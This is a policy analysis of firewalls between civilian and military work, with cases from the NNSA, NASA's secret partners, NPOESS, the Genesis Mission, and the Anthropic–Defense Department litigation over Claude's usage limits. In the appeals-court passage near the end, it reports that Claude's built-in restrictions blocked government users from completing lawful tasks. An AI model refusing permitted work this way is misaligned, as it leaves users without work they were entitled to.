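The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semiautonomous part of the Energy Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, the NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and provides reactors for the Navy. Congress created it in October 1999, after allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. A presidential advisory board under former senator Warren Rudman had called the department incapable of reforming itself.

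Under the 1999 law, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) take orders from the energy secretary and the deputy secretary, through the NNSA's administrator, but not from other Energy Department officials. This barrier protects weapons work from civilian managers, while a firewall for an AGI program is meant to do the reverse. The Clinton administration also bypassed the barrier from the start. President Bill Clinton told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to run the agency himself for the time being, and Richardson gave department officials second jobs inside it until Congress banned the practice.

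Later reviews disagreed about the remedy. In 2009 a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy recommended giving the NNSA more independence. In 2014 a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former defense executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, found that the reform had failed to produce the focused organization Congress wanted. The panel advised putting the agency back under the secretary's full control. Staff in the two hierarchies had duplicated each other's work and argued over who was responsible.

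### NASA's secret partners

NASA was an open agency in which a few cleared officials dealt with the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the spy satellites. Congress did not give it a classified annex. *Spies and Shuttles* (David, 2015) documents these dealings with more than 50 records, most of them declassified. Each side needed the other's equipment and expertise, and the intelligence agencies also wanted to stop NASA's open research from exposing their own work.

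Three weeks before NASA opened, the CIA offered Keith Glennan intelligence on the Soviet space program. NASA later gave help in return. From 1964, two of its engineers worked full-time at the CIA's center for analyzing foreign missiles and spacecraft. Between 1963 and the 1980s, a small group at NASA's Langley Research Center made models of Soviet aircraft, missiles and spacecraft, often from secret photographs, and tested them in wind tunnels.

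NASA also used its credibility to support a CIA cover story. Hugh Dryden, who became NASA's deputy administrator, had helped develop the story that the U-2 spy plane studied the weather. NASA repeated it in public after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and was embarrassed when the Soviets revealed that they had the pilot. In 1962 Dryden was again advising the CIA on a cover story, for its next spy plane, but NASA no longer took a public part.

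The moon program gained a great deal from the NRO. To choose landing sites for Apollo, NASA needed sharper photographs than its own cameras could take. The NRO had canceled a satellite called Samos that developed film in orbit, scanned it and radioed the pictures to Earth. The NRO let Eastman Kodak adapt the Samos camera for Boeing's bid to build NASA's Lunar Orbiter. Boeing's bid was the most expensive of five, but it used proven equipment and won. All five Lunar Orbiters flew successfully in 1966 and 1967.

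| Date | Parties | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| August 1963 | NASA, Defense Department, CIA | NASA may use spy satellite cameras to photograph the moon |
| 1964 | NASA, NRO | The NRO supplies the cameras as classified equipment, for better security |
| August 1965 | NASA, NRO | NASA limits its images of Earth to a resolution of about 20 meters and tells the NRO about related work |
| September 1966 | NASA, Defense Department | Joint committees review NASA's observation of Earth from space |
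| August 1975 | NASA, Defense Department, CIA | A new board protects sensitive technology and coordinates the release of data |

Few people knew about the camera agreements. NASA administrator James Webb received the 1963 agreement, and his associate administrator, Robert Seamans, signed the security annex and the 1964 change. In *SAMOS to the Moon*, a history published by the NRO, Hall writes that it is uncertain whether the NASA board that compared the bids knew of the NRO's connection to the camera, and that many people in both agencies never learned of the transfer.

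The secrecy also restricted NASA's open work. After astronauts on Gemini V photographed sensitive sites in 1965, the CIA's director had intelligence agencies review all astronaut photographs before publication, so outside scientists could not have known which pictures were missing. These reviews continued until 1975, and from 1968 NASA also had to submit its planned photographic experiments before each mission.

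NASA sometimes resisted secrecy. It would not join a satellite program to measure the Earth's shape until the Defense Department agreed to leave most of the data unclassified. In the 1970s the department wanted to encrypt ocean measurements from two NASA satellites because the data could make submarine-launched missiles more accurate. NASA objected, though it did restrict some of the data, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the release of all of it. By then the department's new civilian leaders had decided that releasing the data would not benefit the Soviets. David, who wrote *Spies and Shuttles* (2015), said in an interview with his publisher, the University Press of Florida, that NASA "probably still" works covertly with security agencies.

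### The Genesis Mission: an order without a wall

The Genesis Mission shows how a civilian department now combines open research and weapons work on AI, although it applies AI to science and is not an AGI program. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) puts the energy secretary in charge of carrying it out, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. The order cites no particular statute, depends on funding from Congress, and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president could revoke it.

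Congress has provided only part of a legal foundation. Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law appropriated $150 million for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies, and Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Reorganization* (2025) identifies it as authorization for the project. According to BillTrack50's *GENESIS Act* (2025), a bill to give the whole order the force of law went to committee in December 2025. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, was still calling for such a law in June 2026.

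Most of the early money for the Genesis Mission came from the Department of Energy's existing research funds, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The 2025 law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million, or 43 percent of the new money, for the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency. The department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives figures for all of the department's AI spending, including office software.

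| AI spending, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and quantum office | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 |
| NNSA | 176 | 283 | 225 |
| NNSA weapons work alone | 118 | 220 | 162 |
| Whole department | 769 | 889 | 1,969 |

The NNSA's share would fall from 32 percent in 2026 to 11 percent in 2027 if Congress funded the new office, which would buy AI supercomputers and support Genesis. Without the office, the share would be 29 percent. The Institute for Progress reported that the House had signaled it would not provide the $1.2 billion, while the Senate was still deliberating.

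The order tells the secretary to bring the department's resources for the mission into a "secure, unified platform", the American Science and Security Platform. It doesn't create a classified annex or limit weapons work. Access to the platform depends on classification rules and user vetting. The secretary must report to the president each year on the platform's progress, but the order doesn't require the report to separate civilian from weapons use. The clearest barrier comes from the 1999 law, which protects the weapons side. Under that law, Gil, as under secretary for science, cannot give orders to NNSA staff.

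In June, NNSA (2026) announced the platform's first tangible demonstration, an experimental flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the NNSA's Kansas City plant to design it with AI and two supercomputers and make it partly by 3D printing. In May a team dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah. The NNSA says the process was seven times faster than traditional manufacturing and cost a fifteenth as much.

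Los Alamos opened one of those supercomputers, Venado, in 2024 for unclassified science, then moved it to a classified network in 2025, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use OpenAI's models. Los Alamos plans to replace the lost unclassified capacity with a machine called Vision and to use another, Mission, for classified work. NNSA (2026) expects both to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

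The Genesis Mission expanded to more than 15 agencies in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 scientific challenges, and the Defense Department or the NNSA takes part in eight of them. Some of the eight are medical, such as a search for new uses of existing drugs. Another aims to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

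The boundary is also unclear in work that involves only civilian agencies. The Department of Energy's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* describes a challenge the department shares with NASA mostly as engineering for missions such as a moon base. But the title uses a military term for control of space, and the department says the leading nation will have "an unmatched freedom of action". The weapons laboratories also do civilian research. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

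By October 2026, Genesis had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The latest larger awards totaled $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

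### Protection for the open side, or a foothold for the military

A classified annex has protected open research best where the two sides had separate sites and products. Berkeley and the MIT campus could refuse secret work because Livermore and Lincoln Laboratory did it elsewhere. At NASA, the open and secret work involved the same cameras and views of Earth, so security agencies gained a say in what NASA could photograph and publish. An AGI program would resemble NASA more closely, because a civilian paper on training methods could help a rival copy the annex's model.

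Separate accounts do not protect the civilian side's budget either. For 2027 the administration requested $32.8 billion for the NNSA, about 61 percent of the Department of Energy's total, while proposing to cut the rest of the department by 11 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*. The Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts that office's cut at $1.1 billion. The administration might have sought cuts to civilian science even without an NNSA, so the annex may not be the cause. Congress can at least see the shift and resist it. The House committee recommended a 7 percent increase for the NNSA instead of the 29 percent requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*.

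Classified units have lasted in nuclear work. Livermore continued after the race for the hydrogen bomb ended, and the weapons laboratories continued after the Cold War. But a permanent classified unit doesn't necessarily control the civilian program beside it. Livermore, for example, does not run the civilian laboratory at Berkeley.

The Space Shuttle is stronger evidence of military influence on a civilian program. NASA needed the Defense Department's support to get the Shuttle approved, so it accepted a vehicle and cargo bay larger than its own missions required. David reports that NASA paid most of the program's costs and gave priority to classified missions, while the department refused to pay for any of the orbiters. The department moved its satellites back to rockets after the Challenger accident in 1986 and flew its last dedicated secret Shuttle mission in 1992, but NASA continued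 to fly the larger vehicle until 2011.

A defense department could ask a state AGI program for abilities that only the department needs, leave the civilian agency to pay for the training, and later build its own model. To prevent this, a charter could limit the classified unit to adapting finished models and keep the unit's staff off the committee that plans civilian training. The charter could also require a written order from the civilian head and money from the defense budget for any defense request that would change a training run. An inspector cleared for both sides could then compare the orders with the training records.

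## Programs shared by civilian and military agencies: the NPOESS weather satellites

A joint program removes the barrier between civilian and military work. The agencies on both sides agree on one list of requirements, pay for one system and manage it together. Supporters expect to save money by not building the same thing twice, which would matter a great deal for something as expensive as AGI. The United States tried this with weather satellites, starting the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS) in 1994 and disbanding it in 2010 before launching any satellites.

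### The merger of 1994

Since the 1960s the United States had run two sets of polar-orbiting weather satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civilian weather agency in the Commerce Department, used its satellites for forecasting, climate research and search and rescue. The Air Force used its own to collect cloud images and other data for military operations. The programs clearly overlapped, and Lawrence and O'Connor (1998), in *Overview of the National Polar-Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS)*, count eight attempts over twenty years to combine them before NPOESS.

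President Bill Clinton ordered the merger on May 5, 1994, as part of Vice President Al Gore's campaign to make government cheaper. Three satellites in orbit would replace four. The White House promised savings of up to $300 million in fiscal years 1996 to 1999 in *Convergence of U.S. Polar-Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite Systems and Landsat Remote Sensing* (1994). The savings goal over the program's life was $1.3 billion, according to *The Cost Impacts of Jointness* (Dwyer, Szajnfarber and colleagues, 2014).

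Clinton's directive, reproduced in the White House's *Convergence of U.S. Polar Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite Systems* (1994), also required that the United States be able to withhold critical weather data from an adversary in a crisis or war while its own and allied forces kept using it. Other users would get the data once it no longer had military value. The shared system would therefore give the government a military reason to restrict civilian weather data.

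### Who decided, who paid and whose rules applied

NOAA was formally in charge. It nominated the director of the joint program office and was to operate the satellites. The Defense Department led the purchasing and nominated the deputy director, and NASA contributed new technology. The director answered to an executive committee with one senior official from each agency. The committee had to make sure the program met both civilian and military needs.

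NOAA and the Defense Department each paid about half the cost, while NASA paid for particular projects, such as the spacecraft and launch of a test satellite. The program office signed contracts under the Defense Department's authority and followed its acquisition rules, which gave the under secretary of defense for acquisition the final say over the program's cost, schedule and functions. The three agencies had intended the committee to agree on such decisions first.

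The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that this arrangement had broken down. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009) reports that the under secretary had never attended a committee meeting. The under secretary of the Air Force went instead but could not approve major changes. The liaison committee of 1958 had a similar weakness.

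The acquisition office overruled a cost and schedule plan that the committee had agreed on, and the agencies spent months renegotiating it. The under secretary then refused to approve a new agreement that the commerce secretary and NASA's administrator had already signed. The agencies argued for over a year, mainly about whether the under secretary had to "consult" or "coordinate" with the committee. Defense officials also complained that two senior NOAA officials were limiting what the committee heard about the program, which NOAA denied.

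NPOESS was a partial case of military capture. A civilian agency led the program, but a defense official who did not attend the meetings could block its budget and its goals.

### From $6.5 billion to $15 billion

The first cost estimate for NPOESS was $6.5 billion for six satellites. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010) tracks the program's cost and planned launch dates from the award of the main contract onward.

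| Date of estimate | Total cost | Test satellite | First NPOESS satellite | Second NPOESS satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | May 2006 | April 2009 | June 2011 |
| August 2005 | $8.1 billion | April 2008 | December 2010 | December 2011 |
| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | January 2010 | January 2013 | January 2016 |
| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | January 2011 | March 2014 | May 2016 |

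The later totals cover more years of operation but only four satellites.

The main technical problem was an imaging sensor called VIIRS. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Poor Management Oversight and Ineffective Incentives Leave NPOESS Program Well Over Budget* (2006) found that the committee had received detailed monthly reports of the sensor's problems from December 2002. But the program director insisted until March 2005 that the program's reserves and schedule could absorb them, and the committee did not press him. The committee met only twice between May 2003 and December 2004. By the time the program was more than $3 billion over budget, the contractor had collected $123 million in incentive payments, or 84 percent of what was available. The program director set those payments, although he had a stake in the program appearing successful.

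In November 2005 the NPOESS cost overrun passed 25 percent, the point at which the Nunn-McCurdy law requires the secretary of defense to certify a major defense program or end the department's part in it. To certify a program, the secretary must find, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative offers equal or greater military capability. The required findings did not include whether NPOESS was essential for forecasting hurricanes. Without the certification, the program would have lost half its money.

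The Defense Department certified a smaller program in June 2006, with the agreement of NOAA and NASA. The three agencies cut the satellites from six to four, the instruments from 13 to nine and the data products from 55 to 39, of which six would be of lower quality. European satellites would cover one of the three orbits.

Costs kept rising. In June 2009 the NPOESS Independent Review Team, a panel of senior space experts, said the program had an "extraordinarily low probability of success". The panel advised the White House to settle the agencies' differences and put one of them in charge. It preferred NOAA, with NASA buying the satellites and the military receiving the data.

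### What each side built after the split

The White House's *Restructuring the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010) divided the program, giving NOAA and NASA the afternoon orbit and the Defense Department the morning orbit. The agencies kept a shared ground system, and Europe still covered the orbit in between.

NOAA planned two satellites for its new program, the Joint Polar Satellite System, at a cost of about $11.9 billion, including $2.9 billion it had already spent on NPOESS. The civilian half was therefore expected to cost almost as much as the whole four-satellite program had been in 2006. NASA launched the test satellite in October 2011, and forecasters had to rely on it because nothing else was ready. In 2013 GAO put possible gaps in weather satellite data on its list of high-risk government operations (Space Foundation, 2013). The first of NOAA's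 two satellites reached orbit in November 2017, more than eight years after the original date for the first NPOESS satellite.

Separation let each side set its own requirements, but neither replaced its satellites quickly, and the military took even longer than the civilian side. Congress ended the military's first replacement program within two years of the split. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an air power think tank, warned that the old military satellites were too brittle and that forces would have few alternatives when they wore out. The first satellite of a new military series launched in April 2024.

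### How much the civil-military mix explains

Nobody has calculated what share of the overrun came from combining civilian and military needs. Dwyer and colleagues come closest, having interviewed 57 people from the program and measured how complex its technology and organization became over time. They asked whether joint management was to blame and answered "both yes and no".

VIIRS shows the conflict between civilian and military requirements most clearly. NOAA needed very accurate measurements of radiation, while the Defense Department wanted sharp images, including in low light. Neither agency had an instrument that could do both, so engineers adapted a NASA instrument by changing how it scanned and combining some of its detectors. Those changes later caused problems with scattered light and forced a redesign.

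But civilian agencies also made the system harder to build. After 1999 the program took on climate science, and VIIRS went from 14 channels to 21. NASA's office for the test satellite depended on instruments that the joint program office paid for and controlled, so disputes between the two offices had to go up to the executive committee. The military had little to do with adding the climate mission and the test satellite, which by Dwyer and colleagues' measures increased complexity more than any other decision.

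A purely civilian program could also have had weak control of its contractors. Until 2002, the companies designing the sensors were competing for the final contracts, so they had an incentive to report that each new requirement would cost very little. The program office relied on their estimates.

The dispute about money, by contrast, was between the civilian and military agencies. By 2009 the Defense Department was willing to accept the performance of the old satellites and would not pay for anything better. NOAA was already using better data from NASA's research satellites, so the old standard would have been a step backward. The agencies could neither shrink the program nor fund it properly, because one partner or the other rejected each option. The Independent Review Team thought the program would not survive unless someone resolved this dispute immediately.

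Two comparisons suggest that the military's presence was not the main cause of the early overruns. NOAA's other large satellite project, GOES-R, stayed outside the merger and still had to be scaled back in 2006, the same year as NPOESS, according to GAO's *Environmental Satellites* (2010). And in 2012, two years after the military had left, Spaceflight Now reported that a review panel had found NOAA's oversight dysfunctional and its management arrangement with NASA confusing. *The Cost of Jointness* (Dwyer, 2014), a study of NPOESS and both successor programs, concludes that costs grow when partner agencies try to keep or regain their autonomy. This can also happen between two civilian agencies. The civil-military mix probably did more to prevent NPOESS from recovering than to cause its early problems.

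### Who lost out when money ran short

Climate research lost the most in the 2006 cuts. The agencies gave priority to the weather data that forecasters already used, because civilian and military agencies both needed it. They canceled the sensors for airborne particles and the sun's energy output, along with part of the ozone instrument. They also replaced the sensor for the Earth's heat balance with an older type, which only one satellite would carry.

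The military lost instruments too. Of the four that the agencies canceled without a replacement, one would have detected attacks on the satellite, and another, a radar altimeter, was mainly for the Navy. The cuts fell mostly on instruments that only one group of users wanted, not just on civilian ones. Climate scientists were in a weak position because NASA had a seat on the committee but did not pay for the main system. The 2006 plan left room on the satellites for canceled sensors if someone else paid for them, and in 2008 the committee restored two climate sensors after scientists raised concerns.

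A shared AGI program could make similar cuts. Work on coding and reasoning would be safe from cuts because civilian and military agencies would both want it. A civilian project, such as a medical model for rare diseases, would need its own funding or an official with the power to defend it.

### What carries over to a shared AGI program

Every NPOESS satellite had to carry instruments for several groups of users, and some of those instruments interfered with each other. An AGI program could avoid much of this conflict by training one general model and letting each agency adapt its own copy. Sharing a model could also save more money than sharing a satellite, since nobody has to build and launch each additional copy.

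The agencies would still have to share the training run, so they would need to agree on which abilities get computing time, when the model is good enough and how closely to guard it. On NPOESS, officials studied a disagreement over security requirements for two years before they told the executive committee, and an AI model would be obsolete after a delay that long.

The Defense Department could neglect NPOESS because the department's old satellites were good enough. If it had the same authority over an AGI program, its under secretary would likely attend every meeting and steer the work. Using NPOESS as a guide would therefore overstate the engineering cost of a joint program and understate the risk of military direction.

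When the White House split NPOESS in 2010, it divided the work by orbit, and each side still had to build its own satellites. If an AGI program split up, each partner could leave with the complete model. The military would give up little by leaving, while the civilian agency might lose half its budget and could not recall the military's copy. The Defense Department could therefore win arguments by threatening to leave.

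The lesson about divided authority applies to a state AGI program with little change. Dwyer and colleagues recommend that a single program office with full responsibility and authority develop any shared system. Who owns that office matters a great deal for a firewall. If the program uses defense contracts, its continuation may be decided under defense law, as happened with NPOESS in 2006. A civilian program could avoid this by using civilian contracting rules and its own cost-overrun review, with civilian needs among the criteria.

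The Independent Review Team's plan for NPOESS, which was rejected, is a better model for an AGI program than the joint program or the split into separate civilian and military programs. Under the plan, NOAA would have run the system and worked out with the Defense Department how to meet future military needs. An AGI agency could likewise answer military requests on its own machines. The armed forces would benefit without sharing control, but they would have to accept a civilian agency's terms for a system they might depend on in a war.

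## Use agreements with the Defense Department

Unless its charter forbade all military work, a civilian AGI agency would probably handle most military requests under a use agreement, so the firewall would depend heavily on the agreement's terms.

### What an agreement has to settle

| Term | What it settles | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | What the military may do without asking | "All lawful uses" | A list of tasks, with a new agreement for anything else |
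| Forbidden uses | What the military may not do even if it is lawful | Undefined words such as "mass surveillance" | Named kinds of data, people and decisions |
| Interpretation | Who decides whether a use is allowed | The user | A named outsider, with a deadline |
| Access | Where the model runs | The military holds a copy | The supplier runs the model |
| Logging | Who can see how the military uses the model | Only the user | The supplier or a cleared inspector |
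| Payment | Who pays, and for what | General funding for the supplier | A price for each service |
| Model changes | Who may retrain the model or remove its refusals | The user | The supplier, after both sides test the change |
| Audit | How anyone finds a breach | The user certifies its own conduct | An inspector checks a sample of the logs |
| Suspension | Whether the supplier can stop the service | Only when the contract ends | The supplier can block a forbidden use and keep the rest running |
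| Remedy | What follows a breach | Talks between the parties | A court order or an automatic loss of access |

These terms depend on one another. A ban is hard to enforce if the supplier can't see the logs, and the logs don't help much if the user alone decides what the ban covers.

The supplier's right to suspend service is the hardest term to agree on. Without it, the supplier has no quick way to enforce a limit, but a commander cannot safely rely on a model that somebody else may turn off during an operation. The two sides can reduce this problem by settling doubtful cases in advance.

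### Two agreements about space

NASA and the Defense Department signed an early agreement of this kind on January 21, 1963, covering Gemini, NASA's two-person spacecraft program. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had proposed running Gemini jointly, but NASA's leaders feared this would delay the moon landing and damage the program's peaceful image.

The compromise left NASA in charge and created a Gemini Program Planning Board, with co-chairmen from NASA and the Air Force. The board planned military experiments and made recommendations to the heads of the two agencies. The Defense Department agreed to help pay, and its staff took part in pilot training, launches and flight operations. Each agency also promised not to start another major human spaceflight program near Earth without the other's consent.

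The Gemini agreement mostly covered management. It kept the Air Force from running the program but did little to limit what the military could learn from the flights. NASA carried military experiments, including some that photographed the ground. Under the Space Act, NASA and the Defense Department could take disagreements to the president, so the agreement's strength depended on the president's support for NASA.

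Before the 1988 space station agreement, the Defense Department wanted to keep the right to use the station, while European governments, Canada and Japan wanted it to be peaceful. The agreement reserved the station for peaceful purposes but let each partner decide which uses of the elements it provided, such as a laboratory, were peaceful. In letters exchanged at the time, the United States asserted its right to use its own elements for national security, as it defined the term.

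This rule mattered in practice because NASA was entitled to nearly half of the research space in the European and Japanese laboratories. The United States could approve a military experiment in its own laboratory but needed a European decision to run the same experiment in the European one. No partner could use the rule to deny another its share of the station's resources, such as electricity.

The International Space Station agreement let each partner decide whether a use of its own laboratory was "peaceful," a term the agreement left undefined. That worked because the laboratories were separate objects with separate owners. Countries that shared an AGI program could apply the same rule to data centers, with each host government judging the work done on its territory. The rule would fail if every partner had a copy of the model, because each could then approve its own military uses at home.

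### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented test of a use agreement for advanced AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

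Anthropic's policy for defense users was looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

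The agreement clearly forbade certain uses, but Anthropic had no direct way to detect a breach and no technical way to stop one. After delivering the model to the department or a contractor, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

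### The demand for all lawful uses

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

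Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They disagreed about the limits and how to interpret them. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, calling a company during an operation would be a poor way to settle what a contract allows.

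Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, refused publicly on February 26.

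On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

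### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | First designation | Second designation |
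|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defense procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
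| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. She had temporarily blocked all these measures on March 26. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the department obtained AI during a war.

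### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

In August Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She pointed out that the department had accepted the same two limits for years, had praised Claude and had raised no concern about sabotage until the argument became public. Michael's risk memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had denied the company due process by acting without notice or a chance to respond.

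Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not explain to Congress what milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

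The government's best argument was that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version of Claude to match the company's moral views. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers at the July 30 hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not check them like physical equipment. The lawyers also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

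Lin replied that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the department had no specific reason to expect this from Anthropic. The government was meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory in court would not have preserved the two limits in military use.

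### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly than Lin had read section 3252. According to CCIA, the two judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

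The majority relied on restrictions built into Claude as well as on the contract. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

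A model that refuses a lawful order in combat could get soldiers killed. But the one incident the government repeatedly cited before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it found out. The two limits in dispute were promises by the user, which Anthropic could not enforce inside a deployed model.

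The judges also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict between the two courts, but not why one found retaliation for speech and the other found a contract dispute.

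Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law, arguing from its structure and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. If she is right about that consequence, a supplier that keeps logs and can shut off its system would be in a worse legal position than one that has no way to enforce its restrictions.

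The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline military business, but may not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An early Lawfare analysis accepted some of the concern about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier but concluded that the designation went beyond the law. The accountability argument is a good reason for the department to buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier that offered to leave.

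### After the rulings

Anthropic's victory in August did not clear the company, because the courts addressed separate designations. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, noted that Lin's judgment left the second designation standing. On September 3, Michael confirmed that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its industrial suppliers (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

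The first designation had turned out to be narrower in practice than Hegseth announced. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that it would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with the company.

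On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with the company about the legislative history and faults the judges for relying on a dictionary. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

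### What other companies accepted

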